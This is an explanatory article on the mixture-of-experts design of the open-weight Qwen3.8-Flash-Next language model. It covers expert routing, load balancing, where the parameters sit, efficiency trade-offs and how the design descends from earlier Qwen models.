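# The sparse mixture-of-experts architecture of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

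## What is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and what must a reader know to follow its design?

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a large language model from the Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. It accepts text, images and video and produces text. The team released it on 26 August 2026 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, the learned numbers that determine what the model computes. The release also previewed the architecture Alibaba planned to use for Qwen4, its next generation of models.

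The main network has 125 billion parameters but uses only about 6 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers write this as 125B-A6B, with A for "active". Another 51 billion parameters are in lookup tables that can be stored in ordinary computer memory instead of on the accelerator (the GPU or similar chip that does the arithmetic).

In its technical report, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the Qwen Team states that its goal was to keep the quality of its previous flagship, Qwen3.7-Plus (397B-A17B), with a fraction of the computation. Nearly all the experimental evidence about the design comes from this report by the model's own developers.

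### The release, and the two names

TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026), published earlier on the day of the release, reported that Qwen would release two versions at 11 p.m. Beijing time, a standard one and one in FP8, a format that stores numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16. It also reported that Qwen wanted to give outside developers time to prepare for the full Qwen4 family. Both versions are on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under Qwen's own community licence, and Qwen tags the architecture there as "qwen4_exp". The developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, announced support the same day in LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). They compared the release to Qwen3-Next, which had previewed the Qwen3.5 generation in the same way.

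Alibaba also sells access to a hosted model called Qwen3.8-Flash, without the "Next". According to the model card, the documentation that Qwen published with the weights and that SautronH20 reproduces on Hugging Face, Qwen3.8-Flash is the official production version. It is based on Flash-Next and adds features such as built-in tools and a longer default context. (The context is all the text the model can take into account at once, including the prompt and its answer.) The downloadable model handles 262,144 tokens by default, and users can extend that to a million by changing its position settings. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.8-flash* page lists a million tokens by default for the hosted model, and web search in some regions. It also lists fine-tuning, meaning further training on a customer's own data, as unsupported, so someone who wants to alter the model needs Flash-Next.

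Press coverage in August confused Qwen3.8-Flash with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the open model. iFeng reported in *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Flash，开源下一代Qwen4模型架构雏形* (2026) that Alibaba had released and open-sourced "Qwen3.8-Flash". Yicai's *阿里千问发布Qwen3.8-Flash模型* (2026) used the same name but listed Flash-Next's native context of 262,144 tokens. iFeng also reported a 9.1-point lead over Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the coding test SWE-bench Pro, which matches the gap between 62.5 and 53.4 in Flash-Next's model card. An August benchmark result for "Qwen3.8-Flash" is therefore probably a result for Flash-Next.

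The model's reported size also depends on which parts are counted. SemiAnalysis gives a total of 176B parameters for the main network and the lookup tables. The model card lists another 4B for multi-token prediction, an extra module that drafts several tokens ahead for the main model to check.

### One token on its way through the network

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a modified version of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The Qwen team's changes are easier to understand by comparison with the ordinary version.

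Our example is the prompt "The capital of Peru is". A tokenizer, a program that runs before the network, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary, which has 248,320 entries in this model. We will assume that each of the five words is one token and follow the last one, "is".

The model first looks up each token in the embedding, a table with one row for every vocabulary entry. The row for "is" is a vector, a list of 2,560 numbers, which represents the token from here on. The row is the same in every text, so the vector doesn't yet contain any information about Peru.

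The vector then passes through 48 layers, each with two parts. The first, token mixing, moves information between positions in the text. For example, it can add information about "capital" and "Peru" to the vector for "is". The second, a feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by another matrix. Most of the model's parameters are in these networks. In a mixture-of-experts model like this one, each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

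Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result. If *h* is the vector on arrival, an ordinary layer does this:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Mix}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{Norm}(h'))$$

Norm first rescales the vector to a standard size, which helps keep training stable. The running sum *h* is the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum, so later layers can still use it, and every layer has a direct path to the output. The drawback, as the Qwen Team points out in the technical report, is that all layers draw on one stream, so a feature from an early layer has to compete with everything added after it.

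After the last layer, a final matrix turns the 2,560 numbers into 248,320 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In a well-trained model, "Lima" has a high probability. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next one.

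### Attention, and why long texts are expensive

The standard method of token mixing is attention. At every position the layer computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, it compares that position's query with the key of every position *j* up to and including *i*. A large product of query and key means a good match. Softmax turns the matches into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

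$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. In the example, the query from "is" might strongly match the key from "Peru", so the value from "Peru" would make up much of the output. A layer runs several such comparisons in parallel, called "heads", each with its own learned matrices.

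Attention takes a lot of computation because a text of *n* tokens has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 pairs. For each head in each attention layer, that is about half a million pairs for 1,000 tokens and about 34 billion for the 262,144 tokens that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next handles natively. Doubling the text roughly quadruples the computation for attention but only doubles it for the feed-forward networks. This hardly matters in a short chat, but it matters a great deal for agents, systems in which a model works through a task in many steps while files, search results and its own notes accumulate in the context. In the model card, Qwen gives the growth of such workloads as a reason for changing the attention.

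Attention also takes up memory. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when a new token arrives, so software stores them in a KV (key-value) cache instead of computing them again. The cache grows by the same amount with every token. An attention layer in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has two key-value heads of 256 numbers each, so one token adds 512 numbers for the keys and 512 for the values, or 2 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. At 262,144 tokens, that is about half a gigabyte for a single layer. If all 48 layers worked this way, a conversation of that length would fill nearly 26 gigabytes, on top of the space for the model itself.

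The model runs in two phases that place different demands on the hardware, so a design change can help one without helping the other. In prefill, the model processes the prompt. The accelerator can work on many tokens at once because they are all known in advance, and with a long prompt most of the time goes into attention over the whole context. Users experience prefill as the wait before the first word. In decode, the model generates the answer token by token. Each step takes little arithmetic, but the accelerator must fetch the active parameters and the stored context from memory, so speed depends mainly on how many bytes it has to move.

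### How a model learns, and how researchers compare designs

Training starts from random parameters. In pretraining, by far the longest stage, the model predicts the next token at every position in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more probable. Engineers choose some settings, called hyperparameters. Two come up repeatedly in the Qwen experiments: the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is, and the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. Continued pretraining, on sequences of 256K tokens for this model, then teaches it to use long contexts. The result is a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then teaches it to answer requests, reason at length and use tools.

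The loss measures how well the predictions fit. It is the average, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(\text{correct token}_t)$$

A lower loss is better. A loss of 1.6 corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 20.2% for the correct token, and lowering the loss by 0.01 raises that to about 20.4%. Loss differences in the technical report are mostly of this order. They rarely exceed 0.06, and the team treats differences of a few ten-thousandths as noise. A small average difference can still matter, because it can reflect a large improvement on the few tokens that decide whether an answer is right.

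In an ablation, researchers train two or more models that differ only in one component to find out what that component contributes. Doing this at full size would cost too much, so the Qwen team ran many of its ablations on 25B-A3B models, a fifth of the size of the main network. Results from these models may not carry over to the larger one, so the team checked some of its choices with larger test models or in the opening phase of the real training run.

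### The four changes and the three tests

Alibaba presents the architecture as four changes. In attention, every fourth layer now uses Qwen Sparse Attention, which reads only the blocks of earlier tokens that a lightweight scoring step selects. The other layers keep Gated DeltaNet, a method from earlier Qwen models that compresses all earlier text into a fixed-size memory. In the residual connections, the Gated Residual widens the single stream to four parallel branches, and a learned gate controls how much of each branch enters a layer. In the embeddings, a second lookup near the start of the network retrieves vectors for the last two or three tokens together, whereas the ordinary lookup uses only one token. In optimization, the team trained most of the weight matrices with a newer optimizer called Muon and worked out again which learning rates and batch sizes suit the new design.

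(The third of these got garbled in the press. Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, describes the lookup as working on fragments of two and three characters. The units are tokens.)

The Qwen Team judged every candidate change in three ways. One was quality, which the team measured by the loss and by scores on benchmarks, standard sets of questions in subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The team used both measures because one can improve without the other. Larger lookup tables kept lowering the loss after benchmark scores had stopped improving, while a change to the residual stream clearly improved benchmark scores but had almost no effect on the loss. Where the two measures agree, the technical report often gives only the loss.

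Even both together can miss a fault that appears only after post-training. When the team removed the signal for word order from the full-attention layers, pretraining results barely changed, but after post-training the model was much more likely to keep generating text without stopping. Running post-training for every candidate would guard against this, but it takes a lot of compute. The team says its tightest bottleneck is the lack of a test that predicts the outcome of post-training with less compute.

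The team tested efficiency separately, measuring training, prefill and decode individually. Counting arithmetic operations is not enough, because moving data through memory also takes time. For example, the simplest way to widen the residual stream to four branches adds only four parameters per block and almost no arithmetic, but the accelerator must move four vectors through memory instead of one, and memory bandwidth is the scarce resource in decode.

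In the remaining test, the team checked whether a change shifts the best hyperparameters and whether it makes training more or less stable. A new architecture trained with the old learning rate may look worse than it is because that rate no longer suits it. Unstable training produces loss spikes, sudden jumps in the loss that can force engineers to go back to an earlier saved state and lose days of work. These spikes often show up only in very large runs, so the team tried to provoke them in small ones by holding the learning rate constant at two and four times its best value. Under this stress, the new recipe had to be at least as stable as the Qwen3.5 recipe it replaced.

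Because the weights are open, anyone with the hardware can measure the model's benchmark scores and speed. The download includes the finished parameters and configuration files but not the text Qwen trained on, so outsiders can't repeat the ablations and stress tests.

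## How does the model use only 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters per token?

Each of the model's 48 layers has 513 small feed-forward networks, called experts, and each token passes through only 11 of them. The experts hold about 96% of the main network's parameters, so skipping the other 502 in every layer reduces the number of parameters used per token from 125 billion to 6 billion.

Qwen's router picks 10 of a layer's 512 experts for each token, or about one in 51, and one further expert processes every token. This is much sparser than the teaching example in Vector Institute's *Mixture-of-Experts*, where a layer sends each token to two of its 16 experts, or one in eight.

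### A token's path through the experts

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* doesn't include the routing formulas. The formulas below are from Qwen3-Next, the earlier preview model, whose settings appear in the documentation of vLLM, a program for serving language models. Qwen3-Next also picks 10 of 512 experts, so the new model probably follows the same scheme.

The layer receives a vector *x* of 2,560 numbers, which for our example is the vector for "is". The router is a matrix with one row *w* for each of the 512 experts. It multiplies each row with *x* to get a score, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities:

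$$p_i = \frac{\exp(w_i \cdot x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{512} \exp(w_j \cdot x)}$$

The layer keeps the ten experts with the highest probabilities (call this set *T*) and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one:

$$g_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T} p_j}$$

Suppose there were only four experts, with scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, and the layer kept two. The probabilities would be 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. After rescaling, the first expert would have a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27, and the software would not run the other two.

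Each selected expert then processes *x*. The simplest feed-forward network has two matrices, but these have three:

$$F_i(x) = D_i\,\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(G_i x) \odot U_i x\big)$$

*G* and *U* each turn the 2,560 numbers into 640. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so the result from *G* scales the result from *U*. *D* turns the 640 numbers back into 2,560.

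The output of the layer is the weighted sum of the ten results, plus the result of the shared expert:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,F_i(x) + c(x)\,F_{\text{shared}}(x)$$

The shared expert is the same size as the others but needs no routing, because every token goes through it. The idea is that some processing is useful for all text, and without a shared expert, many of the 512 other experts would have to learn their own copy of it. In Qwen3-Next, *c* is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes for each token.

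The model chooses experts separately for every token in every layer, so "Peru" and "is" can go to entirely different experts. There are about 3 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 10 experts from 512. The word "expert" is a bit misleading, since nobody assigns subjects to the experts. Any specialisation develops during training and depends a lot on how the engineers spread the tokens among them.

### Keeping all the experts in use

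The selection step causes a problem in training. Because the weights depend only on the ten highest scores, the prediction loss from a token adjusts only the ten experts that ran and their scores, without updating the other 502. An expert that happens to score slightly higher at the start therefore gets more tokens, improves faster and scores higher still. If this continued, a few experts would process nearly everything and most of the 125 billion parameters would be largely unused. Uneven routing also wastes hardware, because large training runs spread the experts over many accelerators, and those with fewer tokens have to wait for the one with the most.

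The usual remedy is to add a load-balancing term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{bal}} = \alpha \cdot 512 \sum_{i=1}^{512} f_i\,P_i$$

Here *f* is the share of all assignments that went to expert *i*, and *P* is the average probability that the router gave it. If the router treats all experts equally, each *f* and *P* is 1/512 and the expression after α equals 1. If ten experts split all the assignments and probability equally, it equals 51.2. Since *f* is computed by counting, training can't adjust it directly. Instead, training pushes each *P* down in proportion to *f*, so the busiest experts lose probability fastest. The factor α has to be small, or training would balance the routing at the expense of good predictions. It is 0.001 in the Qwen3-Next settings that vLLM documents.

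*Mixture of Experts (MoE) Configuration*, a guide for the open-source training library MaxText, describes another way to balance the load. This method adds a bias to the routing scores, which keeps the balancing out of the main model's gradients.

The effect of a balancing loss depends heavily on which tokens are counted. Training software splits each batch into micro-batches that different accelerators process, and the easiest method is to compute the loss within each micro-batch and average the results. Qiu and colleagues (2025), including several Qwen researchers, showed in *Demons in the Detail* that this method can keep experts from specialising. A micro-batch in a large run often has only a few sequences. If they are all Python code, the loss pushes the router to spread Python over all the experts, so none of them can specialise in it.

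For example, with two experts, one micro-batch might be all code and go to expert A, while the other is all prose and goes to expert B. Within each micro-batch, one expert handles every token, so the balancing expression (with 2 in place of 512) is at its maximum of 2. Across both micro-batches, each expert handles half the tokens, so the expression is at its minimum of 1. Balancing within each micro-batch therefore penalises this division of labour, while balancing across both allows it.

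Qiu and colleagues therefore added up the counts over the whole batch before computing the loss. This adds little overhead, since the accelerators exchange only one number per expert and layer. In their experiments, with models of up to 42.8B parameters, it improved the language-modelling loss and benchmark scores, and the experts specialised more clearly by subject.

Qwen used global-batch balancing in its Qwen3 models. The technical report doesn't name the balancing method for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, but the team very likely kept it, because five of the ten core contributors also wrote *Demons in the Detail*. They cite that paper in arguing for large batches, which give every expert enough varied tokens at each step. With 512 experts and ten choices per token, a batch of 25.2 million tokens (the size that Qwen's scaling law predicted for one of its test models) would give each expert about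 490,000 tokens on average. The team suggests better specialisation only as a plausible benefit of large batches and reports no measurement of it.

### Where the parameters are

The technical report doesn't break down the 125 billion or the 6 billion, but both can be worked out from the published dimensions. The model card, which lesj0610 reproduces in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-NVFP4*, gives the experts a width of 640, so each expert has 3 × 2,560 × 640 = 4,915,200 parameters. The model's configuration file gives the same width, according to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Qwen 4 - Preview) vs 3.8 27B*, a teardown that a user posted on the model's Hugging Face page. lesj0610, who compressed the experts to 4 bits per number, counted 73,728 expert matrices, which equals 48 × 512 × 3.

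For the other parts, the card gives the number and size of the attention heads. Lynxpda, in *Qwen3.8 Flash Next (qwen4exp)*, a miniature copy of the architecture for debugging, lists several of the real model's matrix sizes for comparison. Together they give this count:

| Part | Calculation | Stored | Used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 48 × 512 × 4.92M | 120.80B | 2.36B |
| Shared experts | 48 × 4.92M | 0.24B | 0.24B |
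| Routers | 48 × 512 × 2,560 | 0.06B | 0.06B |
| Gated DeltaNet | 36 × 57.96M | 2.09B | 2.09B |
| Qwen Sparse Attention | 12 × 51.45M | 0.62B | 0.62B |
| Gated Residual | 96 × 6.60M | 0.63B | 0.63B |
| Input embedding | 248,320 × 2,560 | 0.64B | one row |
| Output matrix | 248,320 × 2,560 | 0.64B | left out of the 6B |
| **Main network** | | **125.7B** | **6.0B** |

A Gated DeltaNet layer projects the token's vector to 2,048 numbers each for queries and keys and 6,144 each for values and an output gate. This takes a 2,560 × 16,384 matrix, or 41.9M parameters. Another 15.7M bring the result back to 2,560 numbers, and small extras make up the rest. In an attention layer, the query matrix also produces an output gate, so it is twice as large as 24 heads of 256 numbers would need. The attention layer's parameter count includes the indexer, which has only 1.6M parameters per layer. Every layer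 has two Gated Residual modules, one for token mixing and one for the experts, each with two 320 × 10,240 matrices and a few smaller pieces.

The active parameters add up to 6.0 billion only without the output matrix, which Qwen appears to have left out. The model uses this matrix whenever it generates a token, and counting it would bring the total to 6.6 billion.

Experts contain 96% of the model's parameters but only 43% of the parameters it uses on a token. In a layer with Gated DeltaNet, token mixing uses slightly more parameters (58.0M) than the 11 experts after it (54.1M). This limits how much sparser routing could reduce the active parameter count. If the router picked five experts instead of ten, the count would fall only from 6.0 to 4.8 billion.

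### Why the published totals differ

SemiAnalysis gives a total of 176B for the main network and the n-gram tables, which is a sum of rounded figures. Some users write 177B, which is closer to the unrounded sum of 176.9B. Tenten's *Qwen Opens Its Qwen4 Architecture Bet Before the Model Family Arrives* (2026) reports that the downloadable weight files total 359,999,963,128 bytes. At two bytes per parameter, that is 180.0 billion parameters, more than either total.

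The remaining 3.1 billion parameters are in the multi-token prediction module and the vision encoder, which converts images and video for the language model. The prediction module is one more layer with attention and experts. If it has a full set of 512 experts, it has about 2.6 billion parameters, which leaves roughly half a billion for the vision encoder.

The model card lists 4 billion parameters for multi-token prediction, which is more than the files can hold. Qwen probably counted the input embedding and output matrix a second time, since the module can use those of the main network. Together they have 1.3 billion parameters, and adding the module's other 2.6 billion gives 3.9 billion. If so, it is a coincidence that the card's figures of 125, 51 and 4 billion also add up to 180 billion, because the card has no separate entry for the vision encoder.

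### What sparsity saves

Using only 6 billion parameters per token mainly saves arithmetic. Processing a token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter used. That is about 12 billion operations for 6 billion parameters, compared with about 250 billion if every expert ran. Attention requires additional operations to compare tokens, and sparse experts do not reduce those. The saving applies during both training and inference.

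Sparsity doesn't save storage. The router can't choose experts until a token reaches the layer, and the next token may need different ones, so all the experts have to stay in memory that can be read quickly. At 16 bits per parameter, they take up 242 gigabytes. LMSYS ran the model on four Nvidia H200 GPUs, with the n-gram tables moved to ordinary memory. Each GPU still held 60.45 GiB of weights, or about 260 gigabytes across the four. SemiAnalysis notes that when the experts are on several accelerators, tokens also have to travel between accelerators in every layer.

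When the model answers a single user, the accelerator fetches only the active parameters from memory for each new token. The teardown compares this memory traffic with that of Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model from the same generation, which uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token. With a context of 262,144 tokens, Flash-Next reads 11.5 GiB per generated token and the dense model reads 66.4 GiB, of which 16.0 GiB is the KV cache. Excluding both models' caches, the dense model reads about 4.5 times as much as Flash-Next.

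That advantage shrinks when a server handles many users together. A dense model fetches its weights once and applies them to everyone's next token. In a sparse model, different tokens need different experts. If *B* tokens choose independently and evenly, the share of routed experts that at least one of them needs is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{10}{512}\right)^{B}$$

For one token this is 2%, for 11 it is about 20%, and for 64 it is about 72%. By this estimate, with 11 tokens in a step Flash-Next fetches as many weights as the 27B model, and with 64 it fetches more than three times as many. The router's choices for real tokens aren't independent, so the true figures will be somewhat lower. Flash-Next still saves arithmetic at any number of users, and on a busy server this often matters more than fetching fewer weights.

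### Is it as good as a dense model of 27 billion parameters?

Neither 125 billion nor 6 billion is a good guide to how capable the model should be. Practitioners sometimes use a rule of thumb, according to which a mixture-of-experts model performs about as well as a dense model whose size is the geometric mean of the total and active counts:

$$N_{\text{dense}} \approx \sqrt{N_{\text{total}} \times N_{\text{active}}} = \sqrt{125\text{B} \times 6\text{B}} \approx 27\text{B}$$

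The rule has no derivation, and taken literally it has the odd implication that doubling the number of stored parameters helps exactly as much as doubling the number in use. Still, its prediction can be checked against Qwen3.8-27B, which is almost exactly the right size. If the rule holds, Flash-Next should match that model with less than a quarter of the arithmetic per token and more than four times the storage.

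Flash-Next does better than that. In the technical report, its base model beats the 27B base model on all 14 benchmarks, by an average of 4.7 points. The margin ranges from 0.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that both models nearly always solve, to 12.2 points on the harder MATH benchmark.

The lead can't all be credited to the experts, because the dense model has neither n-gram tables nor the Gated Residual. In Qwen's small test models, the tables raised the average benchmark score by 2.5 points and the Gated Residual raised it by 3.8. Those gains can't simply be subtracted from the lead, since they were measured at another scale and on a partly different set of tests, but they are large enough that the rule could be about right for the experts alone. Counting the n-gram tables as ordinary parameters would raise the rule's prediction to 33B, though a table lookup is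 hardly equivalent to an expert. The report also omits how many tokens the 27B model was trained on.

The rule is less accurate when comparing models from different generations. For Qwen3.7-Plus, with 397B parameters and 17B active, it gives a dense equivalent of 82B, three times that of Flash-Next. Yet the two base models score about the same, even though the older one trained on three times as many tokens. The rule is useful, if at all, for comparing models with the same architecture, data and training method.

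The technical report does not properly test the sparse design, which would require training a dense and a sparse model on the same data with everything else unchanged. It also has no ablation that varies only the number or size of the experts. The closest experiment removes experts to make room for n-gram tables, so it changes two things at once. Qwen's test models ranged from a 25B model that uses 12% of its parameters per token to a 156B model that uses 4.5%, but the team built them to study other parts of the design. It is therefore unknown whether 256 experts of twice the width would have worked as well, or whether the router needs to pick as many as ten.

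## What did the model inherit from earlier Qwen mixture-of-experts models?

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next inherited its expert layer from Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, which Alibaba released almost a year earlier, in September 2025. That model already had 48 layers with 512 experts each, and sent each token to ten of them plus a shared one. It also used the same layer pattern, with three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. Most of what is new in Flash-Next is therefore outside the expert layer.

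The table below covers Qwen's main open mixture-of-experts models since 2024. The figures for Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B come from Qwen's model cards. The figures for Flash-Next come from its model card as reproduced in Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next-GGUF*, a compressed version of the model. The figures for older models come from Qwen's launch post for Qwen1.5-MoE and its technical reports on Qwen2 and Qwen3.

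| Model | Released | Total | Active | Active share | Routed experts per layer | Experts per token | Layers | Token mixing | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Mar 2024 | 14.3B | 2.7B | 19% | 60 | 4 routed + 4 shared | 24 | attention | – |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | Jun 2024 | 57B | 14B | 25% | 64 | 8 routed + 8 shared | 28 | attention | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Apr 2025 | 30.5B | 3.3B | 11% | 128 | 8 routed | 48 | attention | – |
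| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Apr 2025 | 235B | 22B | 9.4% | 128 | 8 routed | 94 | attention | – |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | Sep 2025 | 80B | 3B | 3.8% | 512 | 10 routed + 1 shared | 48 | 3 GDN : 1 attention | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Feb 2026 | 397B | 17B | 4.3% | 512 | 10 routed + 1 shared | 60 | 3 GDN : 1 attention | AdamW |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Aug 2026 | 2.4T | 95B | 4.0% | 512 | 10 routed + 1 shared | 92 | 3 GDN : 1 attention | – |
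| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Aug 2026 | 125B | 6B | 4.8% | 512 | 10 routed + 1 shared | 48 | 3 GDN : 1 QSA | Muon and AdamW |

GDN stands for Gated DeltaNet and QSA for Qwen Sparse Attention. The Flash-Next row excludes the 51B parameters in the n-gram tables. A dash means the model card names no optimizer. The optimizer entry for Qwen3.5 comes from *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, which uses Qwen3.5 with AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, as the baseline for its stability tests.

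### Smaller experts, and more of them

Early mixture-of-experts models had a few large experts. Mixtral, which Mistral released in December 2023, has eight per layer and uses two for each token, so the router can choose among only 28 pairs. Suppose engineers cut each expert into eight equal pieces and had the router select 16 pieces per token. The layer would store and compute as much as before, but the router would have about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ combinations to choose from. Each piece could then specialise more narrowly. However, the router would be larger, and the matrix multiplications would be smaller, which makes them less efficient on accelerators.

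Qwen used such fine-grained experts from the start. It built its first two mixture-of-experts models by "upcycling", which means starting from a trained dense model instead of random parameters. For Qwen2-57B-A14B, the team copied the feed-forward networks of the 7B dense model several times, shuffled their inner units and cut the copies into experts. It then reset half of each expert's parameters to random values so that the copies would learn different things.

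Experts in later models are narrower relative to the token vector they process. In the first two models, an expert's inner width was about 70% of that vector's length. It fell to 37.5% in Qwen3 and is 25% in every model in the table from Qwen3-Next onward.

The step from Qwen3-30B-A3B to Qwen3-Next shows the effect most clearly, because both models have 48 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. The experts that process one token have a combined width of 3 times the vector in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 2.75 times in Qwen3-Next, so the arithmetic in the expert layer fell slightly, while the parameters in the routed experts rose from 29 billion to 77 billion. According to the launch post, *Qwen3-Next* (2025), the Qwen team made this change because, in its experiments, adding expert parameters while keeping the number of active experts fixed steadily reduced the training loss, provided that the load was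 balanced across the whole batch. The post gives no figures for this, but it is the most direct argument Qwen has published for using as many as 512 experts.

Since Qwen3-Next, the team has scaled the expert layer by a simple rule. With a vector of length *d*, an expert width of *d*/4 and *L* layers, the routed experts contain

$$N_{\text{experts}} = 512 \times 3 \times d \times \frac{d}{4} \times L = 384\,d^2 L$$

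parameters. This gives 77 billion for Qwen3-Next, 387 billion for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, 2.37 trillion for Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B and 121 billion for Flash-Next. In each case that is at least 96% of the model's total, so the vector length and the number of layers practically determine how large the model is.

However, Qwen did not make its models this sparse at every size. Its release list on GitHub includes two smaller mixture-of-experts models from February 2026, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which use 8% to 9% of their parameters per token. The 122B model is nearly the same size as Flash-Next but uses 10 billion parameters per token, compared with Flash-Next's 6 billion.

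### The shared expert leaves and returns

In Qwen1.5-MoE and Qwen2-57B-A14B, half of the experts that processed each token were shared, but Qwen3 had no shared experts. The Qwen3 technical report mentions the removal but gives no reason or ablation for it. The same report introduced balancing experts over the whole batch, so the downstream improvement it describes can't be attributed to either change alone.

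Qwen3-Next brought the shared expert back, but only as one of the 11 experts that process each token. The Qwen team wrote in the launch post that having 512 experts, with ten routed and one shared for each token, made the most of resources without hurting performance, which hardly explains why the shared expert returned. One plausible reason is the larger number of experts. An expert in Qwen3 receives one token in 16 on average, while a routed expert in Qwen3-Next receives one in 51. Without a shared expert, four times as many experts as in Qwen3 would each have had to learn the same general-purpose processing from less text.

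### From attention in every layer to one layer in four

In Qwen models up to and including Qwen3, every layer used standard attention. For Qwen3-Next, the team replaced it in three out of four layers with Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that keeps a fixed-size memory of the earlier text. The team wrote in the launch post that linear attention is fast but weak at recall, while standard attention takes a lot of computation, and reported that a 3:1 mixture consistently did better than either method alone.

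The change cut the KV cache to a quarter of its size. An attention layer in Qwen3-30B-A3B has four key-value heads of 128 numbers, and one in Qwen3-Next has two heads of 256, so each layer adds 2 kilobytes per token in either model. But Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 attention layers and Qwen3-Next has 12. At 262,144 tokens, the cache shrinks from about 26 gigabytes to 6.4.

Such a large cut could have damaged the model's ability to find information in long texts. Qwen tested this with RULER, a benchmark that mostly hides facts in long inputs and asks the model to retrieve them:

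| Context length | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 98.0 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| 128K | 89.1 | 93.9 | 96.0 |
| 192K | 89.8 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| 256K | 82.5 | 91.0 | 93.5 |
| 512K | 78.4 | 90.9 | 86.9 |
| 1,000K | 72.8 | 84.5 | 80.3 |

Qwen3-Next beat Qwen3-30B-A3B at all 15 lengths tested, although it has far fewer attention layers. It also beat the 235B model at every tested length up to 256K except 192K, where it was half a point behind, or about one of the 260 test questions at that length. The launch post claims that it won at all of these lengths. Beyond 256K, the 235B model was consistently better. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the hybrid design, because the Qwen team used different methods to extend the context of the older models, and Qwen3-Next has many more parameters than Qwen3-30B-A3B.

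### Qwen3-Next as the preview of Qwen3.5

Qwen3-Next was an early version of the Qwen3.5 architecture, as Flash-Next was for Qwen4. The Qwen3-Next launch post ended with a plan to refine the architecture into Qwen3.5, and the first Qwen3.5 model appeared five months later. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5* names Qwen3-Next as the base architecture for Qwen3.5.

The preview's results were impressive, but the comparison was loosely controlled. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-Next on 15 trillion tokens, sampled uniformly from the 36 trillion it had used for Qwen3. The base model did better than the dense Qwen3-32B on most benchmarks at 9.3% of the training cost, but some of that saving may not have come from the architecture. If Qwen3-32B saw all 36 trillion tokens, the shorter training alone accounts for a factor of 2.4. The smaller number of active parameters should account for a further factor of about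 11, which would bring the cost below 4%. The actual cost was more than twice that. This rough estimate ignores attention and the time spent moving data, but it suggests that much of the theoretical saving from sparsity was lost on real hardware.

Qwen3-Next's speed advantage over Qwen3-32B grew with context length. With a context of 4,000 tokens, it processed prompts nearly 7 times as fast and generated text nearly 4 times as fast. Above 32,000 tokens, it did both more than 10 times as fast.

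The version without extended reasoning came close to Qwen3-235B-A22B on many tests, but scored much lower when it had to use tools over several steps. On TAU2-Bench, which simulates customer service, Qwen reported scores of 57.3 on retail tasks and 13.2 on telecom tasks for this version, compared with 74.6 and 32.5 for Qwen3-235B-A22B.

Most of the design carried over to Qwen3.5 unchanged:

- the 512 experts, ten routed and one shared per token, with a width of a quarter of the token's vector
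- the 3:1 layer pattern
- attention heads of 256 numbers, of which only the first 64 encode position
- multi-token prediction

Some serving code carried over too. The command that Qwen recommends for running Qwen3.5 in vLLM with multi-token prediction still calls the method "qwen3_next_mtp".

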